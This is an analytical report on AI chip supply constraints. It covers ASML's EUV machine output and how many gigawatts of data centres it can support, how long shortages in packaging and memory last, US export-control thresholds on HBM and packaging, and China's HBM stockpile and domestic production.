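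Patel had expected slower growth. In March he put ASML's output at about 70 machines in 2026 and 80 in 2027, and he thought that even a very aggressive expansion would raise output to only a little over 100 by 2030, because the parts are hard to make. The light source comes from San Diego, one of the two moving stages from Connecticut, and the other stage and the optics from Europe. By his count, each machine has around 18 mirrors, made from many extremely thin layers, and a small defect can ruin one. Few people make them, and training takes a long time. ASML then takes each finished machine apart, flies it to the customer and rebuilds it there, which takes many months.

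If ASML reaches 110 machines in 2028, it will pass Patel's figure for 2030 two years early. Fouquet said the company could do this by using its existing cleanroom space better. But 110 was still a target under study, and in July ASML did not have orders for all of those machines. ASML also depends on its suppliers. In 2025 it told Zeiss, which makes its optics, to prepare for far fewer immersion machines (an older kind of lithography tool) than customers turned out to want. As a result, shipments were weak in early 2026, though ASML expected to make up much of the loss in the second half.

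Chipmakers keep using their old machines as they add new ones. Patel estimated that 250 to 300 were installed at the start of 2026. Adding ASML's expected output to the midpoint of 275 gives 340 at the end of 2026, 425 at the end of 2027 and 535 at the end of 2028. ASML's output would grow by about 30% a year, but the number of machines in use would grow by only about 25%.

Wafer capacity can grow faster than the number of machines. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, told analysts that 30% more machines are planned for 2027 than for 2026, and that they would add about 45% more wafer capacity than the 2026 machines because the newer models work faster. That is about 12% more per machine. ASML also sells upgrades for machines already in fabs, which are especially useful to a chipmaker with no free cleanroom space.

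Logic and memory makers compete for all of this capacity. Memory makers accounted for 49% of ASML's sales of new systems by value in the second quarter of 2026. ASML expected its memory-related system sales to grow by over 75% that year, compared with over 25% for advanced logic. Low-NA orders for 2027 were nearly full by July, so a chipmaker that had not yet ordered would probably have to wait until 2028 for a machine.

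### From EUV machines to gigawatts

AI companies often measure their planned data centres by the electricity they will draw, in gigawatts. Patel estimates how many gigawatts of capacity EUV machines can support by counting the wafer exposures needed to make the chips. He estimates that one gigawatt of data-centre capacity built with Nvidia's Rubin chips needs about 55,000 wafers of 3-nanometre logic, 6,000 of 5-nanometre logic and 170,000 of DRAM. A 3-nanometre wafer goes through an EUV machine about 20 times, once for each of its finest layers.

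- 3-nanometre wafers: 55,000 × 20 = 1.1 million passes
- all wafers, including 5-nanometre and DRAM: about 2 million passes
- one machine in a year: 75 wafers an hour × 8,760 hours × 90% working time = about 590,000 passes
- machines per gigawatt a year: 2 million ÷ 590,000 = 3.4, which Patel rounds to 3.5

Patel doesn't break down the 900,000 passes that remain after the 3-nanometre wafers. If each 5-nanometre wafer also needs 20 passes, those wafers take 120,000, which leaves about 780,000 for DRAM, or between four and five per wafer. DRAM would then take nearly 40% of the EUV time for each gigawatt, mostly because an AI data centre needs so many DRAM wafers.

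Patel expects about 700 EUV machines by the end of 2030, counting those already installed and ASML's output until then. At 3.5 machines per gigawatt, that would be enough for 200 gigawatts of new AI chips a year. This is ten times the capacity he expected the United States to add in 2026 and almost four times the 52 gigawatts a year that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wants by 2030. EUV supply alone would therefore not prevent one company from reaching a goal of that size, but several companies with similar goals could use up the total.

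By Patel's figures, the 3.5 EUV machines needed to support a gigawatt of data-centre capacity cost about $1.2 billion, while the capacity itself costs about $50 billion. AI companies could therefore afford to pay much more for the machines, but paying more wouldn't immediately increase the supply of mirrors or of people trained to polish them.

### What could break the 200-gigawatt ceiling

The ceiling depends much more on some estimates than on others. Each row below changes one of Patel's assumptions and keeps the rest the same. The alternative values are illustrative, except for ASML's output through 2028, which follows its July plan.

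| Assumption | Ceiling in 2030, gigawatts a year |
|---|---|
| Patel's figures | 200 |
| ASML makes 110 machines in 2028 and stays at that level | 216 |
| ASML's output keeps growing by 30% a year after 2028 | 247 |
| The average machine exposes 100 wafers an hour instead of 75 | 267 |
| Each DRAM wafer needs two more EUV passes | 171 |
| Half of all EUV capacity goes to phones, computers and other products | 100 |

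Patel's low forecast of ASML's output has fairly little effect on the ceiling. With 30% growth after 2028, ASML would make about 186 machines in 2030, nearly twice his figure, but the ceiling would rise by less than a quarter, because most of the machines that will be working in 2030 either exist already or are due in the next few years.

Machine speed matters more. MarketBeat's *ASML Q4 2025 Pre Recorded Earnings Call Transcript* gives 220 to 230 wafers an hour for the NXE:3800, ASML's newest low-NA model at the start of 2026. That is about three times Patel's figure of 75. The real difference is probably smaller, because a fab may need longer exposures than those used to rate the machine, and many older machines are slower. Patel also said he was ignoring speed improvements to keep the example simple. Even a modest improvement across all 700 machines would raise the ceiling more than several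 years of extra production at ASML would.

More demanding designs lower the ceiling. ASML told investors that DRAM makers were using more EUV layers in their newest processes. At 170,000 DRAM wafers per gigawatt, even one extra layer takes a lot of machine time. High-NA machines might offset some of this by printing in one exposure patterns that take a low-NA machine several. Intel was using them for some of its processors by July 2026, but ASML said the machines were not yet mature enough to show their full cost advantage.

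Patel's calculation assumes that AI gets every EUV machine in the world, though he acknowledges that phones and computers will get some of them. It also assumes that chipmakers have enough fabs to hold the machines. At 200 gigawatts a year, AI would need 12.2 million advanced logic wafers, more than three times Epoch AI's estimate of the world's supply in 2025. Logic capacity would have to grow by about 26% a year for five years, even if every wafer went to AI. Since TSMC had no spare cleanroom for 3-nanometre lines in 2026, fabs could easily become the limit before EUV machines do.

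AI companies could also use chips that don't need EUV. Patel's interviewer suggested returning to 7-nanometre chips, which fabs can make with older deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines. ASML expected to ship about 130 DUV immersion machines in 2026 and planned 30% more for 2027. Patel thought AI companies might go back to 7-nanometre chips if they became desperate enough, but he expected a large loss of performance. A 7-nanometre die does less computing, so a model has to spread across more chips, and data moves much more slowly between chips than within them.

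As evidence, Patel said that Nvidia's Blackwell chips can run some models about 20 times as fast as the older Hopper chips, although their basic computing speed is only two or three times as high. But he also said that both chips use the same generation of manufacturing process. The example therefore shows how much Nvidia gained through better design and networking, and Patel agrees that some of those gains, but not all, could carry over to a new 7-nanometre chip.

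A gigawatt measures electricity, not computing power. If later chips do more work per watt, AI companies could have far more computing power in 2030 than 200 gigawatts of Rubin chips would give them, without exceeding Patel's limit.

### How packaging, memory, fabs and lithography compare

| Input | Lead time for new capacity | Recent or planned yearly growth | Suppliers | Early signs of expansion |
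|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoWoS packaging | up to a year in an existing building, about two years with a new one | about 86% in 2026 | TSMC, with some work at Intel and OSATs | orders for packaging machines, purchases of existing factories |
| HBM | over two quarters by moving DRAM wafers, about two years for stacking plants, over three years for DRAM fabs | HBM sales roughly doubled in 2025; DRAM as a whole about 25% in 2027 | three | wafers moving from ordinary DRAM, customer deposits, new cleanrooms |
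| Advanced logic fabs | three to five years to full output | TSMC's revenue just over 40% in 2026 | TSMC, about 90% of fabrication | groundbreaking, new cleanrooms, EUV orders |
| EUV machines | orders up to two years ahead | output about 30% in 2027, machines in use about 25% | ASML | ASML's order book, expansion at its optics suppliers |

The lead times are easier to compare than the growth rates, because the packaging figure is in wafers and the EUV figures are in machines, while the HBM and logic figures partly reflect prices. TSMC's revenue covers all its products and rises when customers move to more expensive wafers, so its wafer output probably grows by less than 40%.

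The number of suppliers is a poor predictor of how quickly the supply of an input can grow. Packaging has nearly as few suppliers as lithography, yet its capacity grows about three times as fast. HBM has three competing suppliers but still depends on fabs that take years to build.

The early signs also give different amounts of warning. Orders for packaging machines show capacity that will arrive in less than a year. A new fab is visible two or three years before it makes many wafers. Before chipmakers publish their plans, ASML's sales can show where capacity will grow. The 75% rise in its memory-related sales in 2026, for example, suggests a large increase in DRAM capacity over the following years. Some of those machines will go into newer processes with more EUV layers, so DRAM output will grow by less than 75%.

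### How long a shortage lasts

A shortage ends when supply catches up with demand, so its length depends on the size of the gap and on how fast both are growing. Let *D* be the amount that customers want today and *S* the amount that suppliers can make. If demand grows by a factor *d* each year and supply by a factor *s*, then after *t* years demand is *D* × *d*ᵗ and supply is *S* × *s*ᵗ. Setting them equal gives

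(*s*/*d*)ᵗ = *D*/*S*

and taking logarithms gives the length of the shortage:

*t* = ln(*D*/*S*) / ln(*s*/*d*)

The formula works only if supply grows faster than demand. Otherwise the gap never closes.

Suppose suppliers can meet 80% of demand. The gap is then 20%, and *D*/*S* is 1 ÷ 0.8, or 1.25. The growth factors below are illustrative, but a supply factor of 1.8 is close to the recent growth of CoWoS capacity.

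| Supply factor *s* | Demand factor *d* | Years until the gap closes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 1.3 | 0.7 |
| 1.8 | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| 1.8 | 1.7 | 3.9 |
| 1.8 | 1.8 | never |
| 1.25 | 1.1 | 1.7 |

A shortage can last eight months or never end even when supply grows by 80% a year, as it does in the first four rows. In the last row, supply grows by only 25% a year, about as fast as the number of EUV machines in use, but the shortage ends slightly sooner than in the second row because demand also grows slowly.

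When the two growth rates are close, a small mistake about demand causes a large error in the estimated length of the shortage. If an analyst expects demand to grow by 60% a year and it grows by 70%, the shortage lasts twice as long as predicted. Padded orders cause a similar mistake by making *D* look larger than it is.

The formula also assumes that supply starts growing immediately. If suppliers need *L* years before any new capacity arrives, the gap widens in the meantime, and the total becomes

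*t* = *L* + ln(*D* × *d*ᴸ / *S*) / ln(*s*/*d*)

With a lead time of nine months, the shortage in the first row lasts about two years instead of eight months. This version suits a shortage that suppliers did not expect. TSMC and the memory makers already had new lines on the way in 2026, so the simple formula fits them better.

In the CoWoS forecasts from 2026, investors predicted that the gap would shrink from 20% to 10% in the second half of the year. *D*/*S* would then fall from 1.25 to 1.11, so supply's annual growth factor would be 1.27 times demand's. If TSMC's capacity grew by 86% over the year, demand would be growing by about 47%. At these rates, the remaining gap would close in a little over five months.

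But TSMC's reported plan implies that capacity will grow more slowly in 2027, by 54%, from about 130,000 wafers a month to 200,000. If demand kept growing by 47%, the remaining 10% gap would take about 2.2 years to close. The investors' percentages are rough, so neither estimate is a reliable forecast. Still, slower growth can extend the shortage from months to years even when capacity grows by more than half each year.

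Demand for one part also depends on the supply of the others, so how long packaging stays scarce depends partly on how quickly memory makers can expand. If HBM supply limits growth in accelerator output to 30% a year, and packages stay the same size, designers can use only about 30% more packaging each year. A packaging shortage like the one in the first row would then end in eight months. If memory makers found enough DRAM wafers for accelerator output to grow by 60% a year, the same shortage would last almost two years.

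## Setting export-control thresholds on memory and packaging

US export controls on memory and packaging set limits on the part itself, such as how fast it moves data or how many transistors it has. Forecasts of how long a shortage will last are too uncertain to write into law, and the controls mostly avoid relying on them. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule on HBM in December 2024, one on packaging in January 2025 and one on finished chips in January 2026, then tightened the packaging rule in November 2026.

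### A density limit for high-bandwidth memory

BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) requires a licence to send HBM to China, Macau or any other place under a US arms embargo. The exporter also needs a licence to deliver HBM to a Chinese company in a third country. BIS normally refuses a licence if the buyer is headquartered in one of the restricted places, and normally grants one if a company from elsewhere is supplying its own operations there.

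The rule also applies to SK Hynix and Samsung, because the United States claims jurisdiction over many foreign products made with American technology, software or tools. The rule took effect on 2 December 2024, and memory makers had to comply from 31 December.

The control covers any DRAM with a memory bandwidth density above 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre:

memory bandwidth density = bandwidth of the stack ÷ area of the stack

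BIS argued that a fast processor is wasted without memory that can keep up, and that Chinese AI chips depended on imported HBM. Restricting HBM would therefore slow China's efforts to make its own advanced AI chips.

BIS chose density because designers could get around a limit on bandwidth alone by using more, smaller stacks. If the limit were 500 gigabytes per second per stack, five small stacks at 410 gigabytes per second each would be legal and would together match one HBM4 stack. Splitting a stack would not get around a density limit, because halving both the bandwidth and the area leaves the density unchanged.

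At its basic speed, an HBM4 stack moves 2,048 gigabytes per second. If the stack is roughly the usual size, about 11 millimetres on each side, its area is about 120 square millimetres. Its bandwidth density is then about 17 gigabytes per second per square millimetre, more than eight times the limit. The table shows that the exact area makes little difference.

| Generation | Bandwidth of one stack | Area at which density would fall to 3.3 | Area at which density would fall to 2 |
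|---|---|---|---|
| HBM2, at its original speed | 256 GB/s | 78 mm² | 128 mm² |
| HBM3E, at 8 gigabits per connection | 1,024 GB/s | 310 mm² | 512 mm² |
| HBM4, at its basic speed | 2,048 GB/s | 621 mm² | 1,024 mm² |

An HBM4 stack would escape the control only if it were larger than the biggest die a lithography machine can print. Even HBM2, which dates from 2016, exceeds the limit. An early HBM2 stack covered about 92 square millimetres and had a bandwidth density of 2.8 gigabytes per second per square millimetre. BIS said every HBM stack in production in December 2024 exceeded the limit. Ordinary memory is far below it. A DDR5 module that moves 100 gigabytes per second would be caught only if it fit into 50 square millimetres.

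The memory limit applies only to HBM that has not yet been packaged with a processor. After packaging, the limits on finished chips apply instead, and BIS considered those sufficient. Companies can therefore legally ship HBM to China in a chip whose processor is weak enough to stay below those limits, and a buyer might want the chip only for its memory.

### The exception for older memory

Companies from the United States and close allies can ship HBM without a licence if its memory bandwidth density is below 3.3 GB/s per square millimetre. Early HBM2 qualifies, while HBM3E and HBM4 are far above the limit. The company that designed the finished chip must buy the memory directly, and the seller must ship it straight to the packaging plant, with no distributor involved. The finished chip must normally stay below the limits for controlled AI chips.

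The remaining conditions depend on who owns the packaging plant. A plant owned by a US or allied company, even if the plant is in China, only has to confirm in writing that it packaged the memory and sent it to the designer. Any other plant has to return the finished chips to the memory seller, which counts the stacks in them. If more than 1% are missing, the seller has to find out why before shipping more to that customer or plant. If it can't, it must report the missing stacks to BIS within 60 days.

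The 1% tolerance is tight for packaging, because Epoch AI assumes that 1% to 5% of packages made with the basic version of CoWoS fail. A plant that packages 10,000 stacks and scraps 2% of them would return chips containing 9,800, so an honest plant could trigger an investigation just by discarding failed packages. BIS expected only about ten reports a year, perhaps because sellers can explain most losses. A rule that counts parts this way should either allow for normal yields or require the plant to return its scrap.

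### Measuring the wrong DRAM

The December 2024 rule also changed how BIS identifies the advanced DRAM fabs in China to which the United States restricts equipment sales. BIS had previously set the threshold using "half-pitch", a measure of how closely a chip's features are spaced, at 18 nanometres. Chinese fabs could fit more memory into the same area without reaching that limit by using more compact cells or stacking dies, as HBM does. BIS therefore switched to the area of one memory cell and the gigabits per square millimetre.

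BIS took the new numbers in its DRAM definition from an industry roadmap. Six weeks later, it found that the roadmap described a theoretical 18-nanometre process and that real factories making equivalent DRAM fell outside the definition.

| Criterion for advanced DRAM | December 2024 | January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Area of one memory cell | below 0.0019 µm² | below 0.0026 µm² |
| Memory density | above 0.288 gigabits/mm² | above 0.20 gigabits/mm² |
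| Vertical connections per die | no limit | more than 3,000 |

A die now counts as advanced if it meets any one of these criteria. The last one covers memory prepared for stacking, even if its cells are of an older design. BIS also corrected a note that gave density in gigabytes, although the limit was in gigabits, which are one-eighth the size.

### How the packaging rule works

A fab may not know what happens to the logic dies it makes. A customer can order dies that look harmless and pay a packaging company to combine several into a powerful AI chip. Before 2025, BIS told fabs to be suspicious of any product with HBM and more than 50 billion transistors. It then found that chips with fewer than 50 billion could also exceed its limits, and that Chinese companies were using shell companies and foreign subsidiaries to get controlled chips.

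Those limits are mainly on "total processing performance" (TPP), which is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operand. A chip that performs 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second scores 4,800, enough to make it a controlled AI chip. A chip scoring 1,600 can also qualify if its performance per unit of area is high. A fab can't determine these scores by inspecting a finished wafer.

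BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) therefore puts the burden of proof on the companies that make and package chips:

1. The rule applies when a fab or packaging company wants to export a logic chip made on a 16/14-nanometre or newer process, or with the three-dimensional transistors used in such processes.
2. The company must presume that this is a controlled AI chip for data centres, which means it needs a licence.
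3. It can rebut the presumption if a designer whom BIS trusts attests that the chip's performance is below the limits.
4. It can also rebut the presumption if the fab packages the chip itself, outside China and the other restricted places, and attests that the finished package has few enough transistors.
5. A packaging company on BIS's approved list can give the same attestation for chips that it packages.

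An assurance from any other customer isn't enough. The original lists had 33 approved designers, including Nvidia, Apple and Google's parent company, and 24 approved packaging companies, including Amkor, ASE, Intel and TSMC. Other designers from Taiwan and many US partner countries could count as "authorized" if their fabs reported on them to BIS every quarter.

The transistor count includes every advanced logic die in the package, so two dies with 20 billion transistors each count as 40 billion. The fab estimates each die's total by multiplying the die's area by the highest transistor density the process allows. At 150 million transistors per square millimetre, a die of 210 square millimetres counts as 31.5 billion, even if it actually has 25 billion. In borderline cases the fab can use software to estimate the number from the design file, but BIS noted that some contracts prohibit fabs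 from analysing those files.

Passing the transistor test only removes the presumption. A chip with 25 billion transistors and a score above 4,800 is still controlled. The transistor limit is a screen for identifying products that need closer attention, so it can be less precise than the performance limit behind it.

### A limit that rises on a timetable

The transistor limit for packages without HBM rises in steps that BIS wrote into the rule in advance.

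| Year in which the export is completed | Package with HBM | Package without HBM |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 and 2026 | below 30 billion | below 30 billion |
| 2027 | below 30 billion | below 35 billion |
| 2028 | below 30 billion | no higher limit given, so below 30 billion as written |
| 2029 and later | below 30 billion | below 40 billion |

A package with fewer than 30 billion transistors passes whether or not it contains HBM. The higher limits apply only to packages without HBM.

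BIS didn't explain the steps, but they are probably meant to keep ordinary products outside the rule. A die with 30 billion transistors measures 200 square millimetres on a process with 150 million transistors per square millimetre, but only 100 square millimetres, about the size of a phone processor, on a process twice as dense. As processes get denser, a fixed limit would therefore cover more chips that have nothing to do with AI data centres.

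Suppose an ordinary processor has 20 billion transistors in 2026 and each year's model has 15% more. These processors would reach a fixed limit of 30 billion in just under three years. Under the timetable, the limit stops rising in 2029 at 40 billion, which they would reach in 2031, after about five years. BIS would still have to revise the rule, but about two years later.

Raising the transistor limit to 50 billion could exempt some chips that BIS had already found to exceed its performance limits. The limit could go much higher without exempting chips like Nvidia's Rubin, which has 336 billion transistors, more than eight times the highest limit.

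Allowing a higher transistor count only for chips without HBM also makes sense for now, because most data-centre AI chips need HBM to run at full speed. The condition will become less useful as designers make more accelerators with other memory, such as Nvidia's announced Rubin CPX, which uses GDDR7. Rubin CPX would still be subject to the performance limits, but a smaller chip of the same kind might pass the screen.

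The wording of the timetable has errors that a drafter should avoid. Under a literal reading, the limit for packages without HBM falls from 35 billion transistors back to 30 billion in 2028 and then jumps to 40 billion, which was probably an oversight. Under a summary paragraph in the rule, companies are also to presume that a chip is controlled if its transistor count is below the limit, but in BIS's own explanation the presumption applies to counts above it. BIS's February 2025 correction fixed a different mistake and reprinted both passages unchanged.

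### A bandwidth ceiling for finished chips

BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made it easier to sell some AI chips to China. Since January 2026, BIS has reviewed license applications case by case, instead of presuming denial, for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a total DRAM bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X both qualify. A legal summary on JD Supra defines the bandwidth as the total between the chip and all its DRAM.

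Total bandwidth works better here than it would have for HBM stacks, because the rule adds the stacks together and a chip can't avoid the ceiling by using many small ones. At its base speed, HBM4 would reach the ceiling with a fourth stack, since three provide 6,144 gigabytes per second and four provide 8,192. The ceiling limits each chip's bandwidth but not how much computing power a country can acquire, because a buyer can still get more bandwidth by buying more chips.

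The easier policy applies only to exports from the United States, and an American laboratory has to test the chips first. Shipments from other countries still face a presumption of denial, according to Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026).

Under this policy and the HBM control, a Chinese company may get permission to buy an H200 with its HBM3E attached, but BIS would normally refuse to let it buy the same memory separately. This difference makes more sense if the main aim is to stop China from making its own AI chips than if it is to limit how much fast memory Chinese AI developers can use.

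### The rules in force in December 2026

BIS's latest rule took effect on 19 November 2026. It mainly restricts data centres abroad that rent computing power to Chinese companies, and it applies when the chips they use have a combined TPP above 12 million. That is about 570 chips at the January policy's ceiling of 21,000 TPP per chip. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that the data-centre control leaves out separate HBM stacks, which remain under the 2024 rule.

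The November rule also gives fabs and packaging companies fewer ways to rebut the presumption for designers who are neither approved nor authorized. The remaining options depend on where the designer or its parent company is based. 이 (2026) reported in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* that BIS had sharply cut back the route through approved packaging companies to stop Chinese firms from getting chips through shell companies in third countries. BIS made this change only weeks before the 2027 transistor limit was due to apply, so a company planning to rely on that limit needs to check the amended rule first.

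Designers originally had until April 2026 to apply for approved status, but BIS (2026) extended the deadline to 31 December. After that, a designer from a partner country counts as authorized only if it has applied, and only for 180 days.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | What it mainly relies on |
|---|---|---|
| HBM density limit | in force | a physical property to define the part, few suppliers to make the ban effective |
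| Presumption for advanced chips | in force, harder to rebut since November | a physical property, few advanced fabs |
| Bandwidth ceiling for H200-class chips | apparently still in force | a physical property |
| Condition on production capacity for H200-class chips | apparently still in force | scarcity |
| AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system from January 2025 | mostly rescinded in November | performance limits and country quotas |

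The January 2026 policy is probably still in force because Morrison Foerster's list of the November changes doesn't include it.

### Objections from industry and the case for the rules

Companies complain mostly about the cost of proving that ordinary chips are harmless. The presumption applies from the 16/14-nanometre generation, which is old enough to include many chips for phones, cars and networks. 이 reported fears that the November change would hurt Samsung's contract chipmaking business and South Korean packaging companies, which had used the approved route to process foreign designers' orders quickly. Six of the 24 companies on the original packaging list are South Korean.

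BIS's estimate of the paperwork looks too low. It expected the January 2025 rule to produce 375 more licence applications, plus 1,704 other submissions that would take 385 hours in total. That averages less than 14 minutes per submission, but some include a form with 21 questions about a customer's ownership, address, managers and payments, which a company will need much longer to check properly.

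Sellers also object to losing business. Protests from industry and US allies helped defeat the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS stopped enforcing in May 2025. When BIS (2026) eased restrictions on H200 sales, it said export controls "should evolve with changes in technology" and that the sales would strengthen the American technology industry. The case for selling older chips gets stronger as new ones improve, but raising the ceiling with every generation would give up much of the control's purpose.

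BIS's best argument for the packaging rule is that companies can check what they have to report. A fab knows which process it used and how large each die is, and whoever packages the chip knows how many dies went in, so neither has to trust a customer's description of the product. The rule also puts most of the reporting on the few fabs that can make advanced chips, which are easier to supervise than the much larger number of designers and packaging companies.

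### How each kind of rule ages

Limits based on a physical property don't weaken when production expands. If SK Hynix doubles its HBM output, every extra stack will still exceed the limit of 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre. These limits do become outdated as technology changes. A limit with no upper bound, such as the one on HBM, continues to cover new generations, but it may eventually cover ordinary products too. The exception for stacks below 3.3 will cover almost nothing once manufacturers stop making HBM2.

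A fixed ceiling on the chips a country may buy becomes stricter as the best chips improve. Rubin already has more than three times the bandwidth that the January 2026 policy allows. If the best chips' bandwidth doubled over the next two years and the ceiling didn't move, permitted chips would have less than a sixth as much. BIS can raise the ceiling, but each increase will require a political decision about how large the gap should be.

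Export controls that rely on a small number of suppliers work until a supplier outside the controls can do the same job. The HBM control will stop working when Chinese memory makers can supply enough HBM of their own, regardless of supply elsewhere.

The packaging rule depends less on packaging suppliers than on TSMC, the dominant maker of advanced logic, which has to follow it. New packaging companies can open without weakening the rule, because a fab that sends them advanced dies still has to presume that the chips are controlled. The rule should last longer than one that only restricted CoWoS services, because a rival fab outside US control would take longer to build than a packaging plant.

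Scarcity is the least durable basis for a threshold. The January 2026 policy uses it in one condition, which requires applicants to show that sales to China won't reduce the production capacity available to US customers. While packaging and memory are in short supply, almost any new chip made for China takes capacity from another customer, so BIS could use this condition to refuse nearly every application. Once suppliers have spare capacity, applicants could meet the condition easily.

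Even during a shortage, the capacity condition doesn't restrict chips that already exist. Selling Nvidia's entire 2025 stockpile of H200s to China, for example, would use no new packaging or memory, so the condition would allow it. A government that wants to limit China's computing power would need a separate cap on the number of chips or their total performance.

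## Judging how long a memory embargo holds: the Chinese case

The worldwide HBM shortage should ease once SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron open enough new fabs, but those fabs won't help a buyer that US rules bar them from supplying. For China, what matters is how much memory its companies bought before the control took effect and how soon they can make enough of their own. The first part is a simple division:

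years the stockpile lasts = stockpile ÷ (yearly need − yearly domestic output − yearly leakage)

While the stockpile lasts, an embargo barely reduces chip output. Once the stockpile runs out, the embargo limits output until domestic memory makers can meet demand. The buyer can shorten that period by designing chips that use less HBM, or none. Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, has used old stock, domestic memory and new designs at the same time.

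### How much memory China bought in advance

Memory makers had four weeks to comply after BIS announced the HBM control in December 2024. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, estimate that Samsung sent China 7 million stacks in those four weeks and 11.4 million altogether. Counting other suppliers and routes, they put the total at 13 million. AI Frontiers also reaches 13 million but attributes all of it to Samsung, with 6 million stacks before the announcement and 7 million after. Epoch AI writes of more than 10 million stacks and uses 13 million in its calculations. These estimates probably share a source, so their agreement on 13 million is weak evidence that the number is right.

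Huawei's main AI chip in 2025, the Ascend 910C, uses eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory. The last column of the table accounts for Epoch AI's assumption that a fifth of Huawei's packages fail and the memory in them is lost.

| Estimate | Stacks | Ascend 910Cs at eight stacks each | Working chips after packaging losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct from Samsung, by Patel and colleagues' count | 11.4 million | 1.43 million | 1.14 million |
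| All sources | 13 million | 1.63 million | 1.3 million |
| Huawei's share, if it got 80% of the total | 10.4 million | 1.3 million | 1.04 million |

The 7 million stacks from December 2024 were enough for about 700,000 working chips. Huawei made roughly 800,000 Ascends in all of 2025, so the month between announcement and enforcement gave China enough memory for most of another year's production. AI Frontiers points out that US officials had also signalled the control for nine months beforehand. It recommends much shorter notice for future controls, even though allied governments would have less time to agree to them.

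Epoch AI's assumptions also show how fast Huawei used its share:

- starting stock: 10.4 million stacks
- 300,000 Ascend 910Bs, an older chip with four stacks each: 1.5 million, including packaging losses
- 610,000 Ascend 910Cs: 6.1 million, including packaging losses
- left at the start of 2026: 2.8 million, enough for 280,000 more 910Cs

Epoch AI expects the rest to run out during 2026. Patel and colleagues had expected China to run short by the end of 2025. By either estimate, the stockpile covered at least the first year of the embargo and perhaps most of the second. Some HBM still reaches China through unofficial channels, where it can cost several times more, according to Reuters' *China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026).

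A stockpile also loses value as chips change. Most of the Samsung memory was in 16-gigabyte stacks of HBM2E, the generation before HBM3. Huawei's newest chip that uses HBM, the Ascend 950DT, needs faster stacks of at least 24 gigabytes, so the old ones are useful only for making more 910Cs.

### From HBM2 to HBM3E

China's best hope of replacing imported HBM is ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), its largest DRAM maker. According to Wang's *Mapping China's HBM Advances*, CXMT reportedly began mass-producing HBM2 in the second half of 2024, when that generation was about eight years old. In spring 2025, CXMT planned to mass-produce HBM3 in 2026 and HBM3E in 2027. Wang thinks CXMT skipped HBM2E because most Chinese AI chips already had it, which left little room for another supplier.

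CXMT reached HBM3E ahead of that plan. In late August 2026, The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reported that the company was making it in small quantities. Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory* describes this as risk production, making chips before engineers have finished proving the product. Two Chinese chip designers, Cambricon and Alibaba's T-Head, were testing the memory and could use it in commercial products in 2027.

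Two months later, Reuters gave a less impressive picture. Its sources said CXMT would start limited production by the end of December, although only 20% to 30% of its HBM3E worked, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix. In tests, CXMT's HBM3E performed more like SK Hynix's HBM3 than SK Hynix's HBM3E. It will also probably cost more than foreign HBM3E because CXMT has to discard or rework so much of what it makes.

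If CXMT's yield is 25% and SK Hynix's is 70%, CXMT needs 2.8 times as many wafers to get the same number of good parts, assuming both start with the same number of parts per wafer. But low yields can rise quickly. Suppose every failure came from bonding eight memory dies onto a base die. A 25% yield would then mean that each bond succeeds 84% of the time, and a 70% yield would mean 96%. Raising the success rate of each bond by twelve percentage points would nearly triple output from the same number of wafers. Some of CXMT's losses probably come from faulty dies instead, and those may be harder to reduce.

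Downing (2026) reports in *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* that no Chinese company had HBM in volume by late November. This is consistent with the Reuters report of limited production at a 25% yield. Downing also notes that Huawei ships its own HBM but doesn't name the source, so outsiders can't easily tell how much of it is Chinese.

Earlier forecasts of China's HBM output in 2026 varied widely. Patel and colleagues expected CXMT to make about 2 million stacks, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 Ascend 910Cs. AI Frontiers expected Chinese makers to produce 7 million "dies", enough for about 600,000 working chips if each chip uses eight stacks and 70% of finished chips work. This calculation makes sense only if "dies" means stacks (7 million ÷ 8 × 70% is about 612,500). Seven million single dies, stacked eight high, would be enough for fewer than 80,000 working chips.

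Epoch AI estimates that domestic HBM will supply 240,000 Ascend 950DTs in 2026. At four stacks each, those chips need about a million working stacks. The reports from October and November are more consistent with the lower estimates, and even a million may be too many for a year in which no Chinese maker reached volume production. If those 240,000 chips slipped into 2027, Huawei's total output for 2026 would fall from Epoch AI's estimate of 1.5 million to about 1.26 million.

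Unlike SK Hynix, CXMT has DRAM wafers to spare. It earned 10% of the world's DRAM revenue in the second quarter of 2026, and HBM takes only about 9% of its wafers this year, by the estimates Epoch AI uses. Patel and colleagues think China could make tens of millions of HBM stacks with less than half of CXMT's wafers. In 2025 CXMT lacked the equipment to convert its lines, and in 2026 it still lacked good yields. Once it has both, it can expand HBM production by taking wafers from ordinary memory, without waiting for a new fab.

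### Ascend chips with slower memory

Huawei has avoided part of the shortage by building an AI chip that probably contains no HBM. The Ascend 950PR, in mass production since early 2026, has 128 gigabytes of memory with a bandwidth of 1.6 terabytes per second, half the 910C's bandwidth. In a purported photograph of the chip, the memory sits too far from the logic dies to be HBM. Epoch AI infers that the memory is close to LPDDR and that CXMT could have made it.

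The 950PR takes 80 milliseconds to read its whole memory, while the 910C takes 40 and Nvidia's Rubin takes 13. Huawei therefore designed the 950PR for reading prompts, as Nvidia did with the Rubin CPX. The 950DT, due in the last quarter of 2026, has the same logic dies but uses HBM with a bandwidth of 4 terabytes per second. Huawei can save its scarce HBM for the work that benefits most from it.

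| Ascend chip | Source of memory | Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 950PR | slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
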